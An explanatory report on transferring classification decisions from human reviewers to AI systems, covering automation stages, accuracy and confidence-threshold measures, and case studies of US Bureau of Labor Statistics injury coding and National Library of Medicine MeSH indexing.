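# Handing decisions from human reviewers to AI data systems: stages, criteria and measures of success

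## What is handed over, and in what stages

Many organisations employ people to read records one at a time and make a decision about each, such as which code to give an injury report, which subject headings fit a medical article, or whether to pay a claim. Some now pass part of this work to AI data systems, which classify, code, filter or approve records or actions in volume. A handover is the transfer of such a decision from a human reviewer to an automated system, for some or all items. It can happen in one step or in several. The steps differ in how much a person still sees before or after the system's answer takes effect.

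### One record, five arrangements

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a yearly survey of workplace injuries. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, by Alexander Measure, one of the bureau's economists, gives a typical report: a sanitation worker mopping a gym slipped on the wet floor, fell and fractured their right arm. The report needs five codes before it can enter the statistics: 37-2011 for the occupation (janitor), 111 for the nature of the injury (fracture), 420 for the part of the body (arm), 422 for the event (a fall from slipping) and 6620 for the source (floor).

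A simple rule such as "if the job title contains 'janitor', assign 37-2011" would miss this worker and most others. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) counted 10,325 janitors and cleaners in the 2011 survey, with more than 2,000 different job titles. In over 80% of the cases, the title contained neither "janitor" nor "cleaner". The coding therefore requires either a person who reads the report or a model trained on many reports that people have already coded. The person and the model can share the work in five ways.

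1. A person decides alone. A trained coder reads the report and enters all five codes. Before survey year 2014 the Bureau of Labor Statistics coded every case like this.
2. The system suggests. Software puts "janitor" in front of the coder, who still has to pick a code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* describes a plan to study what such suggestions do to coders' accuracy and productivity.
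3. The system decides and a person checks everything. The five codes are already in the record when the coder opens it, and a coder who does nothing leaves them there. The proportion of answers that reviewers change is the override rate.
4. The system decides, and people check exceptions and an audit sample. Each code comes with a confidence score, the system's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Suppose "fracture" scores 97% and "janitor" 58%, and the organisation has set a threshold of 90%. The fracture code stands without human review and the occupation code goes to a coder. An exception is any item that goes to a person because of low confidence, novelty or high stakes. An audit sample is a random sample of the automated decisions, which people check afterwards.
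5. The system decides alone. All five codes go straight into the statistics, and nobody reads the report unless a published total looks odd.

How safe it is to have people check every output depends on how well they check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), which proposes a way to evaluate systems that read invoices and bank statements, separates four outcomes of a review: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct answer, or refers an unclear case to someone else. The override rate counts corrections and needless changes together and omits accepted errors. A 1% rate could therefore come from a very good system or from a tired reviewer who misses errors.

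### Where the ladders come from

Scales of this kind go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles that set out ten levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and were never intended as guidance for designers. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scales through the levels of driving automation to AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five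 levels for these agents after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvals become meaningless when users stop paying attention.

Rungs apply to individual decisions rather than whole systems. For survey year 2014, the injury coding model assigned 26% of occupation codes and none of the others, so a single report could have one code from the model and four from a person. Permission can also differ between items that a system handles equally well. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, treats what a system can do as only an upper limit on what it is permitted to do. Within that limit, the organisation sets the permitted level according to risk, accountability and whether anyone can undo the action. An agent that saves changes to a code repository passes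 the framework's reversibility test because people can restore the earlier version, but an agent that sends control commands to a chemical process fails it.

### Counting right and wrong answers

In an invented example, an AI system and human reviewers decide whether the injury in each of 1,000 reports is a fracture. The system decides 650 reports, and people decide the 350 on which its confidence fell below the threshold. A panel of experts then answers the same question for all 1,000. The experts' answers are the reference standard, which means they count as correct when people and systems are scored.

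| Who answered, and how | Fracture (experts) | No fracture (experts) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: fracture | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| System: no fracture | 18 | 552 | 570 |
| People: fracture | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| People: no fracture | 20 | 265 | 285 |
| All reports | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The usual measures follow from these counts.

- Accuracy is the proportion of answers that are right: 72 + 552 + 50 + 265 = 939 of 1,000, or 93.9%.
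- The automated share is the proportion of items decided without human review: 650 of 1,000, or 65%.
- The error rate among automated items is (8 + 18) / 650, or 4%.
- Precision is the proportion of the system's "fracture" labels that are right: 72 of 80, or 90%.
- Recall is the proportion of actual fractures that the system finds: 72 of the 90 among its own 650 reports, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.90 × 0.80 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 0.85.

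The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%, F1 is 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55.

A system can have high accuracy and still be useless. One that answered "no fracture" to all 650 reports would be right 560 times (86%) but would find no fractures. The problem gets worse with hundreds of codes, many of them rare. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) therefore reports a macro-F1 score alongside accuracy. This score averages the F1 of every code, so a rare injury counts as much as a common one.

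Recall needs a stated denominator. The system found 72 of the 90 reports with fractures that it settled, or 80%, but 72 is 45% of all 160 reports with fractures, because the other 70 went to people. Terms also vary between papers. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, a 2026 paper on sorting clinical notes, calls the automated share "coverage" and the accuracy among automated items "selective accuracy".

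Suppose the threshold is then lowered, so that the system takes over 150 of the reports that people had been settling. People were wrong on 35 of their 350 reports, or 10%. Assuming the same rate, they would have made 15 errors on these 150, whereas the system makes 12. Total errors fall from 61 to 58, and accuracy rises to 94.2%. But errors on automated reports rise from 26 to 38, and their rate rises from 4% to 4.75%. An organisation that tracks only overall accuracy will record an improvement and miss the increase in errors that nobody reviews.

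Whether the trade is worth making depends on what the errors are. In Lonkar's example, misreading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 does far more damage than getting a letter wrong in a paragraph of text, and a good average can hide it. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical field that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of the items scored 90% are right. Measure's slides describe the injury model's predicted probabilities as roughly equal to the true ones. But a threshold is useful only if errors also become rarer as the score goes up. A system that scores every report at 94%, and is right on 94% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

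A model's most confident answers are not always its most accurate. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) ranked the answers of several language models by confidence and measured accuracy at the top of each ranking. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 92.7% on all answers to 98.7% on the most confident 30%. For DeepSeek-R1, it fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, and on the most confident tenth it was 11.3%. Selecting answers by confidence barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy. An organisation that automated only R1's most confident tenth of answers would have automated mostly mistakes, although the model answered most questions correctly overall.

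A score that works on one kind of item can also fail on another. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) looked at answers that a model had scored at 90% or more. If the scores were calibrated, no more than about 10% of these answers would be wrong. The error rate was 3.9% on a biology test, 7.5% on a cybersecurity test and 38.1% on questions about research papers. The last figure comes from only 21 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 59%, but even 21% is about twice the limit for calibrated scores. In the gym report, good scores on "fracture" are therefore no reason to trust the scores on "janitor".

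The threshold alone does not show how much work a system will take over. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a system that sorts peer reviews into human-written, AI-generated and AI-polished, decided 79% of them automatically at a threshold of 0.80, with 94.7% accuracy on those. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) applied the same threshold to a model that sorts hospital encounters. That model decided only 3% automatically, with similar accuracy on those (93.0%). Lowering its threshold to 0.6 raised the automated share to 8% and cut accuracy to 86.4%; at 0.4, the share was 23% and accuracy 64.3%. Per 10,000 encounters, the three thresholds would produce roughly 20, 110 and 820 automated errors.

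### Shadow tests and audit samples

Results on old records may not hold for new ones, so a cautious organisation also uses shadow testing, which means running the system on live items and comparing its answers with human decisions, without letting those answers take effect. In medicine this is also called a "silent trial", "silent evaluation" or "shadow trial" (McCradden, London and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in context*, 2025). A review led by researchers at Adelaide University found huge variation in how hospitals run these trials and what they measure (*Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, 2026).

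*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless. For a year from September 2022, the existing process for awarding rental assistance continued unchanged. Of the 100, 22 went on to use homelessness services, a precision of 22%. Only 12 had received rental assistance, and the model would have directed help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. The predictions were made before the outcomes, so they could not have used information about them. The count of 22 is slightly uncertain because the assistance may have kept some of the 12 recipients out of the services.

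Once the system's answers take effect, reviewers need an audit sample to estimate its error rate. Coders who see only the 350 low-confidence reports learn nothing about the 26 errors in the other 650. A random tenth of those 650 would contain two or three of the errors on average, which is enough to show that errors exist but too few to measure their rate well. If reviewers check 300 random records and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). On a survey of 300,000 injuries, that would allow up to 3,000 wrong answers to a single coding question.

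### Four decisions

Each organisation that hands over these decisions has to settle what counts as correct. Measure mentions a worker whose job title was "firefighter/paramedic". The classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, and coders disagree about which applies. Accuracy figures mean little until someone has ruled on such cases. The organisation also sets the threshold, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics did by testing many values against expert-coded reports. It decides which exceptions stay with people, including those that should go to a person however high the score. It also decides what reverses the handover. This might be audit errors above a fixed limit, or drift, meaning a change in the incoming items or the rules that makes past accuracy a poor guide. Trust calibration, the matching of reliance to a system's actual reliability, requires a way to reverse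 the handover, because otherwise reliance could only grow.

How hard these decisions are depends on the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists among the traits of a task its criticality, its reversibility and its verifiability, which is how easily someone can check the result. Injury coding has low stakes and is easy to reverse and check, since a wrong code only slightly distorts a table, the Bureau can recode the report, and experts can read it again. Medical indexing is similar. Breast cancer screening is very different, because a missed tumour can be fatal and may be discovered only years later. In a lawsuit, lawyers can judge any single document quickly, but they need to sample the unread documents to know how many relevant ones remain. A benefits agency can often check a claim against wage records, but a wrong decision may leave a household short of money long before anyone checks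 it. Content moderators often disagree about the right answer. A coding agent can delete a file in the time its user takes to read the request.

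## Coding workplace injury reports at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau's injury survey collected about 281,000 case reports a year in 2021 and 2022, according to its *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. Regulators, researchers and state health officials use the totals to decide which industries and hazards need attention.

The coding is a lot of work. Besides the five codes already described, each report needs a sixth for a "secondary source" of the injury, though most reports mention none. Coders in state and regional offices choose from thousands of codes and often call the employer for missing details. Gillman's *Decision Criteria for Using Automated Coding in Survey Processing*, an earlier Bureau paper, lists questions to settle before a computer takes over such work, including who develops the software, what error rate is acceptable,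 how to control errors and what percentage of cases the computer must classify.

### Ten years of automatic codes

The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*, last updated in April 2025 (SOII is the survey's abbreviation). The final column is the simple average of the six fields.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Secondary source | Event | All six |
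|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 25 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 51 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 74 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 91 | 73 | 85 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 73 | 66 | 66 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 94 | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
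| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 81 | 81 |

The Bureau began by automating the coding of occupation, added nature and part of body a year later, and added source and event a year after that. It had no model for secondary source until it changed its software. For 2015, Measure's slides give 57% for nature and 42% for part of body, so the columns are probably swapped in one of the two documents.

The automated share leaves out one stage of the handover. The Bureau first used the model only to check codes that people had assigned, according to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024), a talk by one of the Bureau's data scientists. When the model began to assign codes itself, people still reviewed its work, and Measure describes the automatic codes in the data for 2011 to 2015 as reviewed by the Bureau's coders. The 26% of occupation codes assigned automatically in 2014 therefore overstates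 how much of the work the Bureau had handed over.

The Bureau repeated the sequence when it replaced the model. *Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2018), a survey of projects at statistical agencies, lists the Bureau's new neural networks as tools for finding suspicious codes, with automatic coding likely to follow. The networks took over the coding for survey year 2018. In Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019), Measure said the staff had more time to contact companies and review codes. In 2021 the Bureau switched again, to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

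### The test against experts

The Bureau needed a reference standard better than its own records to find out whether a model codes as well as people do. According to Measure, the Bureau drew 1,000 random cases from the 2011 survey and hid their codes. Three experts, each in a different region, coded every case without looking at earlier data or talking to each other. Experts in the national office settled the disagreements. They could not settle on an occupation code for two cases, which Measure left out of the occupation scores.

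The test compared three sets of answers with the experts' codes. The first was the codes the Bureau originally assigned in 2011. The second came from logistic regression, the method in use until survey year 2017. This method gives every word, word pair and word fragment a weight for each possible code, adds up the weights and converts the sums into probabilities. The third came from the neural network, which builds words from their letters, processes the words in order and assigns all six codes together. Both models were trained on about 1.3 million other cases the Bureau collected between 2011 and 2015.

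| Field | Accuracy: people | Accuracy: logistic regression | Accuracy: neural network | Macro-F1: people | Macro-F1: logistic regression | Macro-F1: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 53.6 | 56.0 |
| Nature | 80.4 | 88.3 | 91.1 | 38.2 | 46.8 | 54.0 |
| Part of body | 84.4 | 88.4 | 91.9 | 62.0 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| Event | 52.4 | 61.3 | 69.8 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 44.4 |
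| Source | 62.8 | 66.7 | 75.8 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 52.4 |
| Secondary source | 79.4 | – | 85.0 | 18.2 | – | 26.2 |

On average across the fields, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than people and 24% fewer than logistic regression. Compared with people, the reduction in errors ranged from 27% for secondary source to 55% for nature of injury.

The 2011 codes in the "people" columns had already gone through automatic consistency checks and reviews at state and national level, and nearly half of the event codes were still wrong. This makes the comparison stronger, because it sets the model against the whole review process rather than one coder working alone. However, the test cases came from the same years as the training cases, so the results show little about how well the model would code later reports.

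Many of the wrong codes were still in the right broad category. When Measure counted only the first two digits of each code, which give that category, people's accuracy on event rose from 52.4% to 82.1%. At that level, logistic regression was slightly less accurate than people on event (81.4%, against 82.1%) and source (77.1%, against 78.7%). This may be partly why the Bureau automated those two fields late, though it does not explain the order. The neural network was more accurate than people on every field at both levels of detail.

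The macro-F1 scores are well below the accuracy figures because of rare codes, which give a model few examples to learn from. The network chose the right event code 69.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 for event was 44.4. People also have trouble with rare codes, and they scored lower than the network in every field. Still, the published count for an unusual kind of accident can be far off even when the count for common falls is good.

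A sample of 1,000 cases also gives unreliable scores for rare codes. If a code applies to only one case in the sample, a single answer can move its F1 from 0 to 1. Even with codes cut to two digits, the network had a lower macro-F1 for occupation than logistic regression (81.0 against 86.2), although its accuracy was higher. Measure advises caution with such scores.

### Three sources of error

Measure divides a model's errors into those that come from ambiguity in the task, those that come from the training data and those that come from the model itself.

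Ambiguity affects experts too. On the 1,000 cases, two experts agreed only 70.4% of the time on average. When two experts disagree, at least one is wrong by the Bureau's rules, so the experts must have been wrong on at least 14.8% of codes (half of 29.6%), not counting cases where both made the same mistake. Better training would fix some of these errors, but for a report that says only "firefighter/paramedic", the Bureau would have to change the question or the classification.

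Such disagreement is common in this kind of work. A review cited in *Occupation Coding of Job Titles* found agreement rates between 44% and 89% for detailed occupation codes. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a language model on 36,062 job descriptions from a health study. The model matched the human codes 42.6% of the time, while human coders agreed with each other 51% to 56% of the time. Even a perfect system will appear to make many mistakes if it is scored against one coder's answers, which is why the Bureau used three experts and a national panel.

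The second source of error is the training data, which came from the same process that got 47.6% of event codes wrong in the test. A model can still learn to code more accurately than the people who produced such data when their mistakes are scattered. Suppose coders read 100 similar reports of a fall, gave 60 of them the right code and spread the other 40 over eight wrong ones. The model would learn that the right code is the most likely and assign it to all 100. If the coders had instead given the same wrong code to 60 of the reports, the model would assign that code every time, and with fair confidence.

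More data of the same kind would not remove a shared mistake, and it may not help much in other ways. *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System*, a study of Canadian hospital records, compared models trained on two years and seven years of data and found no significant difference for most fields. Measure saw no simple way to add many more cases to the Bureau's 1.3 million or to find and correct the errors in the existing ones.

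The remaining factor was the model itself. Logistic regression mostly counts words and neighbouring pairs, so it has trouble with what Oh calls context. For example, "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man" contain the same words but describe different events. Misspellings such as "lansaper" for landscaper are another difficulty. A network that takes account of word order should help most with event and source, and accuracy rose by 8.5 points on event and 9.1 on source, compared with 3.6 or less on the other three fields. The transformer that followed was trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on injury reports. It may have picked up biases from that text, which Oh lists as a problem the Bureau still has to measure.

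### Choosing the threshold

A model that beats people on average can still do worse on some reports. The Bureau therefore looked for the confidence threshold that gives the best mix of model and human coding. The method, set out in Measure's slides, needs reports that have been coded by the model (with a confidence score), by the ordinary human process and by experts.

1. Choose a threshold between 0% and 100%.
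2. For each case, take the model's code if its score is above the threshold, and the human code if it is not.
3. Compare the resulting codes with the experts' codes.
4. Repeat for the other thresholds and keep the one that gives the best overall quality.

In an invented example with 1,000 reports, the model gives 600 of them a score above 80%. It is right on 92% of these, while people are right on 80%. Another 250 score between 50% and 80%, and the model is right on 70% of these and people on 68%. The last 150 score below 50%, and the model is right on 40% of these and people on 50%.

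| Threshold | Coded by the model | Coded by people | Right codes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 725 | 72.5% |
| 80% | 600 | 400 | 797 | 79.7% |
| 50% | 850 | 150 | 802 | 80.2% |
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 787 | 78.7% |

The best threshold is 50%. In the middle band, the model is wrong on 30% of reports and people are wrong on 32%. The relevant comparison is between the model and the people who would otherwise code the same reports. Reports that are hard for the model are also hard for people, so an organisation that compares the model's accuracy in its worst band with people's average accuracy will send too many reports to people.

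The example also shows that this method can easily mislead. The 80% and 50% thresholds differ by only five correct answers in 1,000. In a band of 250 reports, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the model and people is about eight percentage points either way, if they make their mistakes independently, so the lower-scoring threshold could easily be the better one. Trying many thresholds on one sample and keeping the best also tends to pick a lucky one, so the chosen threshold needs to be checked on cases that weren't used to choose it.

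### Adding the cost of a reader

This search counts right answers and ignores the time coders spend. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, accounts for referrals by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of c to a referral. If the model is right with probability p, the expected loss from its answer is 1 − p. The organisation should therefore refer the case when 1 − p is at least c, or equivalently when p is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which c is 0.2, so any answer with a probability above 0.8 stands, whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

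Referring a report to a coder takes the coder's time, and the coder may still be wrong. In the lowest band of the invented example, the model is wrong 60% of the time and a person 50%, so people have to read 150 reports to prevent 15 errors. Referral is therefore worthwhile only if reading a report costs less than a tenth as much as an error. If the organisation would not pay for ten readings to prevent one error, it should let the model code everything and accept 78.7% accuracy. In the middle band, the model should decide even if reading costs nothing.

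*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for referring a case to a human vary from case to case. If a missed amputation distorts the statistics more than a missed sprain, the penalty for referral is smaller relative to the harm from a miss, and the model should need a higher score before its answer on an amputation is accepted.

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows the true probabilities in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different classes, which could suit a system whose scores are reliable for common injuries and unreliable for rare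 ones. The Bureau's search avoids part of the problem by measuring how often answers above each threshold are right, so an answer scored at 80% does not have to be right 80% of the time. But the search depends on the expert-coded sample, which is expensive to make and too small to set a threshold for each rare code.

### Would suggestions help the coders?

Reports below the threshold go to a coder, and the model could show that coder its best guesses. Around 2015 the Bureau of Labor Statistics designed an experiment to test whether this would help, since coders might accept suggestions without thinking, or distrust the computer and ignore good ones.

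The plan called for 1,260 online workers, who would each choose job titles for 24 fictional injury reports. A control group of 60 would see no suggestions. The rest would fall into 12 groups of 100, which differed in three ways:

- whether the instructions described the program as highly accurate or as still under test and prone to mistakes;
- whether the suggestions came with probabilities, in ranked order or with no such information;
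- whether the suggestions appeared before or after the worker's own first choice.

For half of the reports, the probabilities or ranks would contradict common sense, such as a low probability for "firefighter" when someone spends the day putting out fires. Workers who followed the number in those cases would show that they were relying on it instead of their own reading of the report.

The Bureau would have preferred to test its own coders, but it had too few. It also feared that a coder who disliked an early version would never try the suggestions again. Because the study used online workers and simple job titles, it is a weak guide to how trained coders would perform with thousands of codes. The Bureau planned later phases with its own coders but does not appear to have published any results.

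The Bureau now uses AI both to assign codes and to recommend them. The Department of Labor's *AI Use Case Inventory*, which covers the Bureau, lists the injury system as assigning codes, with staff working on complex or uncertain cases. A similar system for the Bureau's wage survey only recommends occupation codes. The inventory rates neither system as high impact.

### Two retreats

The automated share fell twice. It first fell in survey year 2020, from an average of 85% to 66%, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics had people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" because such cases were new and very common.

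A threshold alone could not reliably catch these cases. The model's probabilities for a field always add up to 100% over the codes it knows, so they cannot show that none of those codes fits. A report of a new disease may resemble an old one closely enough to get a high score. The Bureau instead used a word search, which does not depend on the model's confidence. The search was imprecise because it took whole cases away from the model. The automated share for occupation fell by 25 points, more than for any other field, even though the occupation of a nurse with COVID-19 is as easy to code as that of any other nurse.

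The Bureau then added COVID-19 cases to the training data, and the share rose to about 92% in 2021 and 2022. It is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the new data, because the Bureau introduced the transformer in the same year. It also began to collect details of injuries that led only to a job transfer or restricted duties, which changed the mix of reports.

The second fall came in 2023. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications were due within a few years and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics might have to go back to manual coding until it had enough cases coded under the new rules. The Bureau's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* reports that a comprehensive revision of the injury classification took effect with reference year 2023. The occupation classification had last changed in 2019, and only modestly.

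The automated shares follow these dates closely. Between 2022 and 2023, the share for nature of injury fell from 95% to 72%, and the shares for the other four injury fields fell by between 8 and 15 points. The share for occupation, whose codes stayed the same, rose from 83% to 89%. The modest 2019 revision of the occupation codes caused no visible fall. The Bureau does not explain the 2023 figures, but if the model or its general setup had been at fault, the share for occupation would probably have fallen too.

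Such a revision changes some of the codes a report receives. In Measure's older slides, the gym worker's fracture is coded 111 and the fall 422. In Oh's 2024 slides, they are coded 124 and 4312, while the occupation code for janitor is still 37-2011. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had to migrate its training data to the new system. Software can do this where a category has only a new number, but where the revision splits a category in two, someone has to reread the reports to decide which new category each one belongs to.

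Measure had hoped that a neural network would make the change easier, because much of what it learns, such as that "RN" means a nurse, stays useful when the codes change. The model still assigned between 72% and 84% of the codes in the injury fields in 2023, so the Bureau never had to return to fully manual coding. Language models that need no coded examples could in principle code cases after such a change. The system in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* works with any occupational classification, but its accuracy was 42.6%, which suggests that it is still worth converting old cases to the new codes.

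When the automated share of codes fell from 92% to 81%, the coders' share more than doubled, from 8% to 19%. In 2020 it had gone from 15% to 34%. The Bureau could absorb the extra work because it still had trained coders in the state offices. It has long worried about losing them for other reasons, and argues against running the survey less often partly because states could not keep skilled staff with an uneven workload. An organisation that lets its coders go once the automated share reaches 92% has no one to handle the exceptions when the rules change.

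The table of automated shares stops at 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published detailed injury data for 2023 and 2024 in January 2026 and plans to publish the next set in 2027. The table shows that the Bureau relied less on the model under the new classification, but it has no accuracy figures to show how well the model performed.

### Watching for changes that nobody announces

Both retreats had obvious causes, since the pandemic was in the news and the Bureau had planned the new classification years ahead. Other kinds of drift are harder to see, such as a new type of machine in warehouses or a change in how employers fill in the form. For these, Measure advises moving slowly, keeping humans in the loop, continually reassessing the model and holding back a sample of cases for people to code, even where the model is confident. The sample also gives the Bureau new human codes for training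 the model.

The check depends on how accurate the human coders are. In the 2011 test, ordinary coding was right on 68.3% of occupations and the network on 78.6%, so if a coder and the model disagree on a held-back case, the coder is more likely to be wrong than the model. A rise in disagreements might mean the model has got worse or a state office has hired new staff. To tell which, the Bureau has to send the disputed cases to experts, along with some cases where the coder and model agree, since both can make the same mistake.

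Accuracy on rare codes is still hard to check. A held-back sample of 500 reports would estimate overall accuracy to within about four percentage points, but it would usually contain no examples of a code that applies to one report in 1,000. The Bureau would have to deliberately add cases with these codes, for example by searching the reports for particular words, as it did for COVID-19.

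## Indexing medical articles at the US National Library of Medicine

The National Library of Medicine runs PubMed, a free search engine with more than 36 million records of medical research. Most of these belong to MEDLINE, a collection drawn from about 5,300 journals. Each MEDLINE article is tagged with terms from a fixed vocabulary, the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). An article about heart attacks gets the term *Myocardial Infarction*, so a search for that term finds it even if its authors never use the phrase. Doctors can miss a study that lacks the right term, and so can teams writing systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on one question.

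Human indexers read the full text and chose roughly 10 to 15 terms per article. Indexing is harder to score than injury coding because an indexer can pick any number of terms from a vocabulary in which many overlap.

### From suggestions to full automation

The Library automated its indexing in stages. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) and *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (NLM Technical Bulletin, 2021) describe them.

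| Date | What the system did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The Medical Text Indexer (MTI) suggested terms | Indexers chose the terms |
| 2011 | MTI indexed 14 journals first (51 by 2015) | Indexers reviewed the results |
| 2015–2016 | MTI indexed some limited classes alone: very old citations, published comments and a batch from the backlog | Indexers handled nearly everything else |
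| 2019–2021 | A new version, MTIA, indexed some journals automatically (40% of them by 2021) | Curators scanned every result at first, then selected sets |
| April 2022 | MTIA indexed all MEDLINE journals | Curators reviewed selected sets and a random sample |
| April 2024 | A neural network, MTIX, replaced MTIA | Curators reviewed about a third of articles |

Indexers' use of the suggestions rose from about 16% in 2002 to 62% in 2014, according to earlier research that Wilson (2025) cites in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*. The suggestions' precision also rose, from 30% in 2007 to at least 60% in 2014. Giustini and colleagues note that some experienced indexers ignored the suggestions altogether, while newer ones relied on them heavily.

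The National Library of Medicine came under pressure to automate further as the volume of articles grew. MEDLINE gained 734,052 indexed citations in 2013 and 1,279,327 in 2023, according to *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025). In a public question session in February 2024, the library said that the backlog had peaked at more than 850,000 citations and that an article typically waited one to three months for its indexing terms. Some waits were longer, averaging 145 days for articles that people indexed in full in fiscal year 2021, according to the library. Automation cut the wait to about a day and cleared the backlog.

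An article in the backlog has no MeSH terms. The Library was therefore choosing between incomplete terms the next day and fuller ones months later. This helps explain why it automated indexing for every journal, even though the system found only about half the terms that human indexers assigned.

### What people still check

While MTIA handled only some journals, the Library's curators, all former indexers, could scan every automatic result, but a million articles a year were too many. By September 2022 they were reviewing a random 10% of each day's articles, every article from certain journals, and categories that the Library considered risky or important (National Library of Medicine, *NLM Office Hours*, 2022). By 2024 about a third of articles received human review (NLM Technical Bulletin, *MTIX*, 2024).

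The Library chooses most of the articles that curators review by how much their indexing affects searchers. Genes and proteins are among the most frequent search topics in PubMed. Searchers also use publication types, such as "clinical trial" or "systematic review", far more than other terms, so curators check every citation with the most important types. Failing to mark a trial as a trial does much more harm than omitting a term for a side issue, because a team reviewing a treatment may never see the trial.

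The Bureau of Labor Statistics sends a report to a coder when the model's confidence is low. MTIX also scores each term, and the Library uses the scores to identify an article's main topics, but its published criteria for human review concern subject matter and known ambiguity. These criteria protect the most important searches, but they also mean that an unusual article in a less popular field can go without human review no matter how unsure the model is.

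Review by category is better at catching wrong terms than missing ones. The Library keeps a list of terms that MTIA tends to assign when an article uses a metaphor, and curators check every article that has one of them. Articles that should have one of these terms but don't are left out of this check, so only the random sample can reveal the omission.

Researchers outside the library have begun to measure how much the curators change. Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026), in *Characterizing curation*, downloaded all 25,439 records added to PubMed over five days, including some from outside MEDLINE, and then downloaded them repeatedly to look for changes. In that time, 1,084 records went from "automated" to "curated", and curators had changed the terms in 23% of them. Another 110 went from automated to fully human indexing, and the terms changed in every one. The 23% figure counts a record as changed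 if any of its dozen or so terms changed, so the rate for single terms is probably much lower.

### Scoring a system against an imperfect indexer

The Library's standard test runs the system on articles that people have already indexed and scores its terms against theirs, so the test can cover tens of thousands of articles at little cost. However, it counts any difference from the original indexer's terms as a mistake, even though two indexers often choose different terms for the same article, just as injury coding experts disagree about codes. It also gives all mistakes the same weight. If the original term is *Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, assigning the broader *Cardiomyopathy* lowers the score as much as assigning an unrelated heart condition.

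The scores depend heavily on the reference standard.

| System and year of report | Reference standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA, 2022 | Curators' corrections, from title and abstract (about 20,000 articles) | 94% | 86% |
| MTIA, 2022 | Original human indexing (about 500,000 articles) | about 80% | 52–60% |
| MTIA, 2024 | Original human indexing (about 32,000 articles) | 74% | 49% |
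| MTIX, 2024 | Original human indexing (same test) | 76% | 72% |
| MTIX, 2024 | Original human indexing (185 articles) | 72% | 67% |
| MTIX, 2024 | The same 185 articles after re-judging | 88% | 69% |
| MTIX, 2024 | The same, with partial credit | 92% | 70% |

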